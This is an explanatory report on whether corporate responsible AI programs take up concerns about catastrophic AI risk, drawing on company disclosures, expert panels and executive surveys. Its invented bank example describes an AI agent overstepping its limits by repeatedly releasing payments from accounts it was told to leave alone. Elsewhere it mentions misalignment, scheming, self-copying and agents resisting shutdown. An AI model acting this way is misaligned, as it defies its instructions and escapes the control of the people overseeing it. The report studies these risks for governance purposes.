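# What happens to catastrophic-risk concerns inside corporate responsible AI programs

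## What are responsible AI programs, and what would it mean for one to address catastrophic risk?

A responsible AI program is the set of people, policies, reviews and controls by which a company governs the AI it builds, buys or uses. Banks, insurers, retailers and software firms run such programs, mostly to keep their AI lawful, fair and secure and to protect personal data. Some AI researchers and the heads of several leading AI companies have warned of a much larger risk, that advanced AI could cause mass deaths or losses, or escape human control. A large company usually acts on a concern only after documenting it, making someone responsible for it and setting a control. The responsible AI program is the obvious place to do this for concerns about AI.

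### Who runs a program

Most companies give their responsible AI program to people who already look after something similar, very often personal data. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries in spring 2024 and published the results with the software vendor Credo AI as *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025). Privacy teams held primary responsibility for AI governance in 22% of cases, though the IAPP's audience leans towards privacy, which probably raises that figure. Legal and compliance teams also held it in 22% of cases, followed by IT at 17%, data governance at 10%, ethics and compliance at 6% and security at 5%. Risk management was not among the leading functions, but 40% of respondents expected it to become more involved.

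These teams are small, and most respondents expected to need between one and ten more people in the following year. They may report to the general counsel, the chief information officer, the chief compliance officer or, more often in smaller companies, the chief executive. Some 39% of respondents had a committee that discusses AI, usually senior people from several departments who handle cases the core team cannot settle. Other companies have appointed a chief AI officer. *The rise of AI accountability* (2026), by the standards body BSI, which sells AI governance training, found little evidence that any one arrangement prevents failures better than the rest. It also found that companies typically create the chief AI officer's post to speed up adoption, which may make it harder for that officer to reject a project.

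In most large companies the program also feeds into enterprise risk management, the company-wide process of listing, ranking, assigning and controlling risks to the business. That process produces a risk register, which gives each risk a likelihood score, an impact score and an owner. Financial firms also divide this work among "three lines of defence". *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) describes this division in the case of Australia's financial regulator. Business managers own the risks of what they run, specialist risk staff set the method and challenge the managers, and independent reviewers tell the board whether the system works.

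### How one use of AI passes through

Review starts with an intake form, where a team that wants to use AI describes the purpose, the data, the supplier and the people affected. The form is often an old privacy questionnaire with AI questions added. IBM, for example, one of the IAPP's case studies, adapted the tool it had built to track privacy assessments. The choice of questions matters because later reviewers work mostly from the answers.

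Intake should also establish who is answerable for the system. A developer (a "provider" in the European Union's AI Act) builds an AI model or system, and a deployer uses one in its business or products. A company can be both, and its duties depend on its role. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a readiness guide for organisations outside the EU, asks companies to classify their role for each system and name a business owner, then identify who can suspend the system and which committee hears about serious risks.

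The next step is to rate the risk. In late 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed that financial firms rate each use of AI on its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it, according to a law firm's summary, Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The amount of scrutiny depends on the rating. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the policy of the chipmaker NVIDIA, under which a product on the highest of five risk levels needs a detailed risk assessment and the approval of an independent committee. One level down, the head of the business unit approves it. On the bottom two levels, engineers only have to document their test results. If someone underrates a case at the start, it may therefore never reach a senior person.

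Mastercard's process, another of the IAPP's case studies, illustrates how a review works. A core team of lawyers, compliance officers, policy experts and data scientists screens AI initiatives from every department. It concentrates on those that use personal information or could affect people, society or the company's reputation, and calls in specialists as needed. Potentially high-risk initiatives go to a council of senior leaders, co-chaired by the chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer. The team and the council then advise the department on concrete steps to reduce the risk. Effects on "society" could include mass harm, but the case study's worked example is an intellectual property problem.

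After launch, staff monitor whether the system still does what they approved it to do, and reassess it when it changes or causes harm. An MAS review of bank practice, *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), describes much the same process, from identification and inventory through validation to monitoring. Apart from NVIDIA's policy, these accounts all describe ordinary AI governance. They are relevant to catastrophic risk only by analogy, in that they show the processes a concern would have to go through.

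### Catastrophic risk, and why it sits apart

Catastrophic risk is the chance of mass harm from AI, for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, though laws set their own thresholds. People could cause such harm by misusing AI, for example to build a weapon. It could also come from misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues aims that conflict with those of its designers or users. For example, a system scored on how many complaints it closes may learn to close them without answering them. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A misaligned system usually does limited damage if staff can switch it off. The serious concern is a misaligned system that nobody can switch off, or that nobody realises they should switch off.

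A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. An AI agent uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision, so it can take wrong actions as well as give bad advice. Several developers of frontier models publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when a model has them. A deployer normally has no such framework and gets most of its information about the model from its supplier.

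The word "risk" also poses a difficulty. Fry, drawing on the legal scholar Julia Black, argues that some AI technologies present deep uncertainty, where nobody can calculate the probability or size of a bad outcome. A risk register requires a number for both. Whoever enters the likelihood of loss of control is therefore guessing, and how far up the company the matter goes depends on that guess.

Responsible AI and work on extreme risk mostly grew out of different communities. *It is currently hodgepodge* (Varanasi and Goyal, 2023) traces responsible AI to research on AI ethics, work on AI for social good, and movements for explainable systems and for fairness, accountability and transparency. Its typical questions concern systems already in use, such as whether a hiring tool marks women down or whether a bank can explain a refused loan. Companies have since given this work formal procedures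 and its own job titles. Work on extreme risk began with philosophers, a few computer scientists and small research institutes, who asked what would happen once machines outperformed people. It later moved into the safety teams of companies that build frontier models, and it uses terms such as alignment, control and dangerous capabilities. People in both fields care about human oversight, but a privacy lawyer who reads "misalignment" on an intake form could easily take it for a mismatch with company policy.

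### Four outcomes and a test

If a concern about catastrophic risk does get into a responsible AI program, it helps to check whether the original harm is named, whether someone is responsible for addressing it, and whether the program's control would reduce it.

If the answer to all three is yes, the program has *translated* the concern into the company's own categories, with an owner and a control that still address the original harm. The translation can omit the word "misalignment" without losing anything, as long as it still describes what could happen. A *diluted* concern keeps its name and often has an owner, but the program has narrowed it so much that the control no longer addresses the harm. A *dropped* concern is absent from the program's lists, reviews and reports. A concern is *passed on* when the program assigns it to another unit, a supplier or the government, and the question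 about the control must then be put to the recipient.

Answering that question about the control takes judgement. One way is to imagine that the feared event is already under way and ask what the control would do. For example, a written rule that the agent must follow instructions would do nothing to stop an agent that is already ignoring them.

Two related terms are easy to confuse with these outcomes. An acknowledgement is a public statement in which a company recognises that an AI risk exists or is relevant, whether or not it describes a response. It can therefore answer the question about naming without answering the other two. Decoupling is a lasting gap between an organisation's formal policy and its daily practice. Even a well-written register entry can be decoupled from practice, for instance if it lists a stop switch that nobody connected.

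### One concern at an invented bank

A hypothetical bank uses an AI agent, built on an outside supplier's frontier model, to investigate payments held by its fraud filters and release those that look sound. A payments clerk notices that the agent has twice found another way to release money from accounts it was told to leave alone. She writes to the responsible AI team that the agent could act against instructions across thousands of accounts before anyone stopped it, and that because other banks run the same model, the fault could appear in all of them at once. The bank could record her message in any of these forms.

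| Outcome | Entry in the risk register | Owner | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | "Agent releases payments against instructions, across many accounts, faster than staff can stop it" | Head of payments | The payment system itself caps hourly releases; a person approves large ones; staff rehearse cutting off the agent's access |
| Diluted | "Unintended agent actions: agent may give inaccurate reasons for a release" | Model validation team | Yearly accuracy test on past cases; training for clerks |
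| Dropped | No entry; the intake form still reads "internal tool, medium risk" | Nobody | None |
| Passed on | "Model behaviour: see supplier contract" | Supplier, through the vendor management team | Yearly questionnaire; supplier's frontier safety framework on file |

The translated entry works whether or not anyone at the bank believes in misalignment, because a cap that the payment system enforces applies equally to a disobedient, confused or hacked agent. Fintech News Singapore reports a similar proposal in Singapore, a framework for agents in finance that covers how a firm authorises an agent's actions, when human oversight starts and what the firm records. But the cap addresses only half of the clerk's message. The other half is about what the same model does at other banks, which one bank cannot limit and which could plausibly reach catastrophic size. It makes sense to pass that concern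 to the supplier and the regulator, so a single message can lead to both a cap and a referral.

Dilution is harder to spot, because the accuracy test is real work and worth doing. An agent could pass it with 99% and still disobey. Nobody need have acted in bad faith, either. A reviewer looks for the nearest existing heading, and the headings to hand come from familiar problems: Hogan Lovells, a law firm, lists hallucinations, security vulnerabilities and infringements of personal data among the growing risks behind MAS's draft guidelines. "Hallucination" is the closest of those to what the clerk saw, and it is not very close. (The final guidelines do apply to AI agents, as Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* notes, and MAS intends to consult in 2027 on what further guidance for agents would help.)

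One reason to pass the whole concern to the supplier is that the bank cannot retrain the model. But a questionnaire would not have stopped any of the payments. In Singapore, the bank would also remain accountable under the final guidelines MAS issued in October 2026, which cover the AI in the services financial firms deliver even when a third party developed or runs it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

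### What the evidence can show

Outsiders almost never see a company's risk register, so they rely on substitutes such as public disclosures, which contain only what the company chooses to state. Disclosures can show that a company acknowledges a risk, and sometimes who is responsible for it, but they seldom describe a control in enough detail to show whether a concern was translated or diluted. Outsiders also can't tell a concern that was dropped from one that nobody raised.

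Survey results depend heavily on which questions are asked and how they are worded. In the IAPP's survey, 77% of respondents said their organisation was working on AI governance. When BSI asked more than 850 business leaders in 2025 whether they had an AI governance programme, 24% said yes. The two figures can both be right, because the surveys reached different people and an organisation can be working on AI governance without having a programme. BSI also cites a survey in which 83% of organisations had an AI steering committee or taskforce, or intended to set one up. If a questionnaire has no question about loss of control, its results cannot show whether companies think about it.

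Field studies should come closest to showing what people do, and they are the best evidence available for distinguishing dilution or decoupling from actually addressing catastrophic risk. But few of them involve observing people at work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners and found that 106 used interviews, while only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people on the job. Most of what researchers know about practice inside these programs therefore comes from staff describing it themselves.

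## Which AI risks do the world's largest companies acknowledge in public?

Large companies publish a good deal about AI, in annual reports, ethics principles, governance policies and sustainability reports. Most of it concerns threats to the business or familiar harms such as unfair treatment and leaked personal data. Very few companies mention that AI systems could acquire dangerous capabilities or act against people's aims, and all of them build general-purpose models. The researchers behind these findings looked for such risks, among other things, so the results bear directly on catastrophic risk, but they cover only what companies publish.

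### How MIT FutureTech studied 200 companies

The broadest study of these documents is *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), from the research group MIT FutureTech. It covers the world's 100 most valuable listed companies as of 15 December 2025, including Apple, Walmart, JPMorgan Chase and Saudi Aramco. It also covers 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000, including Porsche, Hilton and Tata Steel. Of the 200, 186 deploy AI, but only 15 develop general-purpose models.

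In early 2026 the team searched each company's website, fetched its latest annual report and sent AI agents to look for documents the search had missed. A language model sorted the 13,999 search results, and a human reviewer decided which documents to keep. Of the 539 kept, 223 were annual reports, and the rest included sustainability reports, statements of AI principles and corporate policies.

The team then checked the documents against the 24 risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that draws on 74 earlier frameworks. Software extracted 7,085 passages containing at least one of 165 terms, from "chatbot" to "reward hacking". A language model classified each passage by whether it acknowledged a risk and, if so, which one. The standard for acknowledgement was low, since a company did not have to describe any response to the risk. A human reviewer then examined the evidence for each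 company and risk and made the final decision.

To test the model, people independently coded a sample of 500 passages. They agreed with the model somewhat more than they agreed with one another. That is a modest standard, because their agreement with one another on whether a passage acknowledged any risk ranged from 0.43 to 0.72 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A few different coding decisions could halve or double a count of two or four companies, but they could not close a gap between two companies and 41.

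In June 2026 the team also emailed the companies a list of the documents it had found and invited corrections. The emails reached 173 companies, and 16 replied. This is a weak check, since the other 157 may have agreed with the list or never looked at it. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, and MIT FutureTech also receives money from some of the companies in the sample. Saeri and colleagues say that no funder influenced the analysis.

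### Which risks companies mention

Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged none of the 24 risks. Among the 1,000 largest, an estimated 62% acknowledged none (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%).

The second figure depends on weighting. Each top-100 company counts once, because the study includes all of them. Each of the 100 companies sampled from the lower ranks counts nine times, because it represents nine of the 900 companies there. About 35 of those 100 acknowledged a risk, as did 68 of the top 100, so the estimate is 68 + (35 × 9) = 383 companies out of 1,000, or 38%. The other 62% acknowledged none. Because of the weighting, a small percentage can come from a single company. Wolters Kluwer, a Dutch information and software company, was the only one in the sample to acknowledge that some AI vendors "may be tempted to cut corners" to stay competitive. It counts nine times, so the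 estimate for the largest 1,000 is 0.9%.

Of the top 100 companies, 41% acknowledged discrimination as an AI risk, more than any other risk. Weapons and cyberattacks followed at 35%, then fraud and scams (29%), loss of privacy (26%) and the devaluation of human creativity (25%). These five risks account for more than half of all acknowledgements.

The risks closest to catastrophe were among the least acknowledged. Four companies (4%) acknowledged dangerous capabilities, which are AI abilities that could enable mass harm, such as deceiving people, designing weapons or self-copying. Two (2%) acknowledged misalignment. None acknowledged power centralisation (the concentration of power among those who control advanced AI) or competitive dynamics (the race to deploy AI at the expense of safety).

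Thirteen of the top 100 companies develop general-purpose AI. Of these, 11 acknowledged discrimination as a risk, four acknowledged dangerous capabilities, and only two, Google and IBM, acknowledged misalignment. Both statements on misalignment are limited. In one line of the May 2024 version of its frontier safety framework, Google says that protection against systems acting against humans "may require additional Framework components", which leaves the response for later. IBM lists deceptive "scheming" among misaligned actions by AI agents, alongside biased choice of tools and people using an agent for something it was not meant to do, so a reader could easily mistake misalignment for one more quality problem.

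None of the 185 companies in the sample that do not develop general-purpose AI acknowledged either misalignment or dangerous capabilities. These companies include nearly all of the sample's banks, insurers, retailers, manufacturers and drug companies, so they are a better guide to the typical responsible AI program than the general-purpose AI developers are.

### Which risks experts consider most severe

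Whether this pattern is a problem depends on which risks matter most, and there are no statistics on catastrophes that have not happened. Much the same team had therefore surveyed experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after reading one another's answers and reasons. The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, mostly in Europe and North America, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Panelists rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, with 125 for misalignment.

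For each risk, experts assigned probabilities totaling 100% to five levels of harm over the following five years. "Severe" harm included up to a million deaths, or losses of $100 million to $10 billion. "Catastrophic" harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to society on a similar scale, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts made separate estimates for a future in which companies and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks and one in which they take practical, cost-effective steps.

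The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 without new safeguards. It put the chance at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18.0% for power centralisation, about 17% for misalignment and 16.6% for competitive dynamics. With practical safeguards, the estimates fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities, 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, 9% for misalignment and 7% for competitive dynamics, but all 24 risks stayed above 5%.

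There are reasons to treat these very high numbers with caution. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and each rated the areas they already worked on. Earlier research has found that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a proven record do. The percentages also can't be added together, because a single disaster could fall under several headings. The ranking is probably more useful than the numbers themselves, but it is not very precise either, because the five risks with the highest average severity all score between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5.

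The panel also rated who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for addressing it. It judged AI users and the wider public the most vulnerable but assigned them little responsibility. It placed most responsibility on the developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. It considered information, finance and national security the most exposed industries.

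On a scale where 4 means "highly responsible" and 5 "primarily responsible", the expert panel gave deployers an average of 3.8 for misalignment and 4.1 for dangerous capabilities, compared with 4.9 on both for general-purpose developers. If the panel is right, a bank that runs someone else's model should not leave misalignment entirely to the supplier. But the experts agreed much less about middling ratings than about extreme ones. The question also combined three things: how far an actor ought to lead on a risk, how able it is to address it, and how much it contributes to the harm. A deployer might score high on the first and low on the second.

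### Severity and acknowledgement compared

Saeri and colleagues ranked the risks by the panel's estimate of severe or catastrophic harm without new safeguards, and again by how many top-100 companies acknowledged them. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.16, where 1 would mean the same order, 0 no relationship and −1 the reverse order.

| Risk | Top-100 companies acknowledging it | General-purpose developers acknowledging it (of 13) | Experts' estimate of severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 |
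|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 11 | 39% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 8 | 50% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 9 | 44% |
| False information | 16% | 6 | 52% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 4 | 54% |
| Misalignment | 2% | 2 | 39% |
| Power centralisation | 0% | 0 | 50% |
| Competitive dynamics | 0% | 0 | 53% |

The correlation is slightly negative, but it is too uncertain to show that companies avoid mentioning the worst risks. The calculation covers only 23 risks, excluding the welfare of AI systems because experts had interpreted that question in different ways. With so few risks, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from −0.54 to 0.28. That range runs from a fairly strong tendency to mention severe risks least to a weak tendency to mention them most. The data do make it unlikely that companies' public statements closely follow severity as these experts see it.

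The severity measure combines "severe" and "catastrophic" harm, and an expert could count a loss of $100 million as severe. Misalignment and discrimination both score 39% on this measure, so the correlation gives no reason to think that companies have those two in the wrong order. The case for criticising developers' near-silence on misalignment rests on the responsibility ratings. The panel held general-purpose developers primarily responsible for both risks, but most of them acknowledged only discrimination. The mismatch between severity and acknowledgement is much clearer for dangerous capabilities, power centralisation and competitive dynamics.

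Companies do respond to risk to some extent. In the top 100, the chance that a company acknowledged a risk rose by about 7 percentage points with each point of sector vulnerability on the panel's five-point scale. Financial firms, for example, often mention fraud. The experts also considered finance extremely vulnerable to misalignment and dangerous capabilities, yet none of the 39 financial companies in the sample acknowledged either. This may be because banks have long dealt with fraud but have not yet encountered an AI system that resists correction, though the study did not ask companies for their reasons.

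### What "weapons and cyberattacks" means in company statements

Of the top 100 companies, 35% acknowledged weapons and cyberattacks, so one of the risks experts consider most severe does seem to get attention. But the category is broad, covering malware written with AI, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A company counts if it mentions any one of these.

The supplement to Saeri and colleagues' study quotes four companies under this heading. Two of them, Google and Microsoft, describe harm that their own technology could do to others. Google describes a model capable of "fully automating opportunistic cyberattacks" on poorly defended organisations. Microsoft, in a report for the G7's voluntary Hiroshima scheme, considers a model that gives real help to someone planning destructive attacks, including on critical infrastructure.

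The other two companies describe risks to themselves. T-Mobile expects attackers to use AI to get past its security controls and hide the evidence. PepsiCo says that generative AI may help attackers "enhance existing or create new malware", which may increase its cybersecurity risks. These are sensible disclosures to investors, but better firewalls at PepsiCo would not stop someone from using a model to attack a power grid. All four quotations are about cyberattacks, and none mentions biological or chemical weapons.

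The supplement does not divide the 35% into the two kinds, and the researchers chose their four examples as illustrations, so the examples do not show how common each kind is. But only eight of the 35 companies develop general-purpose models. The other 27 include nine financial firms and five from a group made up mainly of miners, energy companies and manufacturers. A soft-drink maker or a bank has no frontier model that others could misuse, so when it mentions AI-enabled attacks it most likely means attacks on itself. If so, the 35% reflects concern about ordinary IT security much more than concern about mass harm.

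If only the eight developers had mass harm in mind, the figure for this risk would drop from 35% to 8%, and the correlation between severity and acknowledgement would move from −0.16 to about −0.26. The new correlation is still well inside the original interval, so the overall conclusion stays the same. But this risk was the only apparent example of companies and experts agreeing about a catastrophic risk, and most of that agreement would disappear.

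Similarly, four of the five companies that the supplement quotes under "devaluation of human creativity" (Disney, L'Oréal, Apple and Qualcomm) write about copyright and other intellectual property, mostly their own or claims against them. The label suggests concern for artists and writers, but only the fifth company, the Japanese trading house Itochu, writes about creative workers, in its case performers whose voices AI has copied.

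### What annual reports add

Companies choose most of what they publish about AI, but the law prescribes some of it. Every company listed in the United States must file an annual report, known as a 10-K, with a section on the most significant risks to the company or its securities. Companies that file false or incomplete reports can face lawsuits and enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 30,000 of these filings for AI terms. The share of companies that mention AI in the risk section rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. For 2024, 26% of companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business.

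To see which AI risks companies acknowledge, the researchers read 444 sentences from the filings of 50 companies. These were the ten largest US technology firms, 20 companies picked at random, and 20 that had just begun to mention AI as a risk but did not mention it in their business description. On average, each filing had 11 sentences on legal risks, such as the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act; eight on competitive risks, such as adopting AI too slowly; and five on risks to society, most often cyberattacks, fraud and breaches of privacy.

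Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used the same MIT catalogue to classify the statements about society and found none about dangerous capabilities. Many of the statements were vague or formulaic. The large technology companies tended to attribute harm to other people's misuse of AI and seldom discussed their own role in causing that harm.

British reports show a similar weakness. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) used language models to classify 9,821 UK annual reports and found that mentions of AI risk had grown quickly. But there was almost no growth in statements with some substance, such as a specific mechanism, control or target, which appeared in just 4.3% of reports in 2025. The rise in mentions is therefore poor evidence that companies are doing more about the risks.

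The absence of dangerous capabilities from the US filings is less damning than it looks, because the rules require a company to report what could significantly hurt the company or its investors. Harm to the public counts only if it leads to a fine, a lawsuit, a lost customer or a fall in the share price. This may be one reason why discrimination features prominently in company documents, since anti-discrimination law turns harm to members of the public into a cost for the company. A catastrophe that wiped out a large part of the economy would also hurt shareholders, but a lawyer drafting a risk section is unlikely to start with that risk.

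### Does silence mean neglect?

The most obvious objection to this evidence is that a company can manage a risk without publishing anything about it. It may want to keep its methods from competitors, or its lawyers may fear that an admission will be used against it in court.

Google's and Amazon's annual reports, read alone, give the wrong impression of which AI risks the companies acknowledge. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no mention of dangerous capabilities in the 2024 annual reports of ten technology companies, including these two. Yet both have published frontier safety frameworks that discuss such capabilities at length. Google's describes a model that could acquire resources and use them to run additional copies of itself, and Amazon's discusses how automated AI research could speed up the development of weapons.

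Saeri and colleagues avoided that mistake by collecting many kinds of document, but their method still has gaps. They left out model cards, in which developers describe individual models, because they wanted to study corporate governance rather than single products. Their website search included the words "bias", "ethics" and "governance" but not "safety", which may have favoured the vocabulary of responsible AI. The effect is probably small, because a safety policy would usually contain one of the other search words and AI agents ran a separate search.

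A bigger gap is that the sample excludes OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which were not listed companies when the team drew it. These are some of the developers with the most to say about extreme risk, so the results do not describe the frontier of the industry. Their absence matters less for the finding on misalignment. Even if all three had been included and had acknowledged misalignment as a risk, the count would have risen from two of 13 developers to five of 16, still far below the share that acknowledges discrimination.

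Secrecy also doesn't explain why companies discuss some risks and not others. A company that fears lawsuits or competitors has reason to keep quiet about discrimination, privacy and fraud too, yet many companies discuss all three. The reason must have something to do with the risks themselves. A company may think misalignment is irrelevant to its business, too speculative to publish, or someone else's responsibility, or it may never have considered it.

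The strongest evidence about deployers is that all 185 companies leave misaligned AI agents out of their annual reports, AI principles and governance pages. Any one retailer or insurer might have good controls against this risk and not mention them, but it is much harder to believe that many companies have such controls and none mentions the risk. More likely, few of them had misalignment or dangerous capabilities on their lists of risks when the team collected the documents in early 2026. The omission doesn't show whether a company dropped the concern or passed it on to its model supplier.

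Acknowledging a risk also doesn't show that a company is acting on it. Research on environmental reporting has found that companies sometimes disclose a problem instead of changing what they do. Saeri and colleagues wanted to match each risk with the measures a company takes against it, but gave up because the descriptions lacked detail. They found that 71 of the top 100 companies report at least one measure to reduce AI risk. Only 68 acknowledge any risk, so at least three report a measure without acknowledging a risk.

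## What do surveys of executives and AI governance staff ask about, and what do they leave out?

Executives may admit to worries in an anonymous survey that their company would never put in its annual report. Since 2024, several consultancies have surveyed executives and AI governance staff about AI, two of them together with Stanford University. Most gave respondents a list of risks and asked which were relevant or which the company was acting on. None of the published lists includes mass harm or misalignment, and only one survey, by the consultancy EY, seems to have asked about loss of control. Some lists have a broader option about AI systems acting on their own, which is the closest these surveys come to direct evidence on catastrophic risk. The rest of their results concern ordinary AI governance.

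### Which risks respondents could choose

The most complete public questionnaire, also the oldest, comes from a survey described in *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024). In February and March 2024, Stanford and the consultancy Accenture surveyed senior executives at 1,000 organisations with annual revenue of at least $500 million. The researchers screened out companies that saw no relevant AI risks and expected no AI regulation, so the results probably overstate concern among large companies. They asked executives which risks were relevant to their company's current and future AI systems, and respondents could tick any of 13, or "other" or "none". Respondents most often chose privacy and data governance (51%), cybersecurity (47%) and reliability (45%).

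The option closest to catastrophic risk was "societal risks", whose examples were threats from autonomous or semi-autonomous decisions, threats to political stability, and national security concerns. Respondents who feared losing control of AI and respondents worried about an election could both have chosen it. Reuel and colleagues do not discuss the result for this option, but it was outside the top three, so no more than 45% of respondents can have chosen it.

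The follow-up questions were narrower. Respondents said which measures their companies used against various risks, and the researchers turned the answers into a maturity score. One component of the score, "societal and environmental wellbeing", includes democratic values in its definition, but its only question is about environmental footprint, with measures such as carbon statements and energy-efficient hardware. This design in effect diluted concern about autonomous decisions, because a company that had ticked "societal risks" for that reason would have had to report its precautions under other headings. Testing for harmful behaviour, for example, comes under reliability.

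In the same survey, 88% of respondents agreed that the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build, will be responsible for mitigating "all associated risks", rather than the organisations that use them. However, 72% agreed that employees and end-users will play a pivotal role in identifying and mitigating risks. If everyone answered both questions, at least 60% agreed with both statements, which don't fit together very well. The 88% figure is probably better evidence of a general wish to rely on the supplier than of a considered division of responsibility. The MIT FutureTech expert panel, by contrast, held that organisations deploying the models share responsibility for misalignment.

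Stanford's AI Index, an annual compilation of data on AI, has since run a similar survey with McKinsey. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) describes the latest round, which ran from December 2025 to January 2026 and covered about 500 organisations. Its respondents were responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk management or AI investment, so they resemble the staff of responsible AI programs more closely than the other surveys' respondents do.

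Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists all 15 risks, with the share of respondents who considered each one relevant and the share who said their organisation was actively mitigating it. Respondents most often considered inaccuracy (74%) and cybersecurity (72%) relevant. Far fewer chose the options that could include mass harm, with 12% choosing national security, 7% (about 35 people) physical safety and 4% political stability.

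More respondents, 44%, chose "Autonomous/unintended system actions". That could equally cover an agent that resists being switched off or one that emails the wrong customer. McKinsey's own examples of agents doing the wrong thing are unintended actions, misuse of tools and operating outside guardrails, so many of the 44% may have been thinking of fairly ordinary mishaps.

Only 29% said that their organisation was actively mitigating such actions. This gap of 15 percentage points between concern and action is the largest for any of the 15 risks, and it is on the option closest to loss of control. McKinsey's summary omits it and instead describes the gaps for intellectual property and personal privacy as especially pronounced, although these are 11 and 10 points in Stanford HAI's figures.

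McKinsey kept a similar option in its broader annual survey, which 1,719 people at all levels of seniority answered in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) lists "unauthorized or unintended action" among 15 risks that organisations might be working to mitigate. It also divides cybersecurity into attacks on technical weaknesses and attempts to trick people. The published question is only about mitigation, so a company that worries about a risk but does nothing looks the same as one that isn't worried.

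EY has surveyed executives twice, with 975 respondents in 21 countries each time. According to EY's *AI adoption outpaces governance as risk awareness among the C-suite remains low* (2025), the first round took place in March and April 2025 at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. EY compared the answers with a separate survey of consumers. On average, 53% of consumers were concerned about whether companies would keep to responsible AI principles, compared with 38% of chief executives and 23% to 28% of executives in other roles.

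EY also asked about harm to society. Its *How responsible AI can unlock your competitive edge* reports that consumers worried significantly more than executives about misinformation, manipulation and effects on vulnerable people. Deccan Chronicle's *CXOs Need To Do More To Build Customer Trust*, which covers EY's Indian results, reports that 61% of Indian consumers were concerned that AI could "spiral beyond human control". It gives a single figure of 27% for executives who shared concerns about job losses, misinformation and loss of control. This suggests that EY did ask executives about loss of control, but we can't tell from the 27% how many were concerned about it.

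For the second round, EY (2025) surveyed executives in 11 roles in August and September 2025. This time the main risk question was about harm that companies had already suffered. EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* lists non-compliance with AI regulations (57%), damage to sustainability goals (55%) and biased outputs (53%) as the most common problems. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Firms Lose Average of £2.9m to AI Risk* reports that poor training data was also near the top in Britain. A question about past losses cannot capture respondents' worries about a catastrophe that has never happened.

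PwC (2025) surveyed 310 US business leaders, all directors or above, in late September and early October 2025. Its published questions cover the benefits of responsible AI, the effectiveness of companies' practices, the barriers they face and who leads the work, but not which risks concern respondents. The list of nine benefits includes a better return on AI investment and a protected brand, but not preventing harm to people outside the company.

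| Survey | Fieldwork | Respondents | Option closest to catastrophic risk | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford and Accenture (Reuel and colleagues) | February–March 2024 | Senior executives at 1,000 organisations | "Societal risks", including autonomous decisions | At most 45% |
| McKinsey and the AI Index (Stanford HAI) | December 2025–January 2026 | Governance, risk and investment staff at about 500 organisations | "Autonomous/unintended system actions" | 44% relevant; 29% mitigating |
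| EY, first round | March–April 2025 | 975 senior executives | Apparently loss of control | 27% in India, for three worries combined |
| EY, second round | August–September 2025 | 975 senior executives | None among the reported losses | – |
| PwC | September–October 2025 | 310 US business leaders | No published question on which risks matter | – |

None of the published questions to corporate AI staff is directly about whether AI could kill large numbers of people or escape human control, or about who in their company would deal with that possibility. Reuel and colleagues came closest by asking respondents whether they agreed with the statement that generative AI is enough of a threat to require globally agreed governance, but the statement didn't specify the threat. They report how many respondents agreed with two neighbouring statements, but not how many agreed with this one.

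The published questions also don't separate the next year or two from the next ten. Reuel and colleagues asked about current and future systems together. A risk manager might reasonably think that loss of control is irrelevant to the company's current chatbots but a serious danger by 2035, and could give only one answer to cover both views.

### Why a missing option hides a concern

The AI Index and McKinsey survey shows, on a different subject, how a missing answer option can hide an influence on companies. In the latest round, 33% of organisations said that the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, influenced their decisions on responsible AI. The previous year's questionnaire did not offer the framework as an answer, so the earlier results showed no sign of its influence, although NIST had published it in 2023 and some companies were almost certainly using it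 already.

"Autonomous/unintended system actions" was also new in the latest round, where it was the sixth most widely recognised of 15 risks. Part of that concern must be recent, because companies have been adopting AI agents quickly. But without an earlier figure, nobody can tell how much of it existed before the survey included the item.

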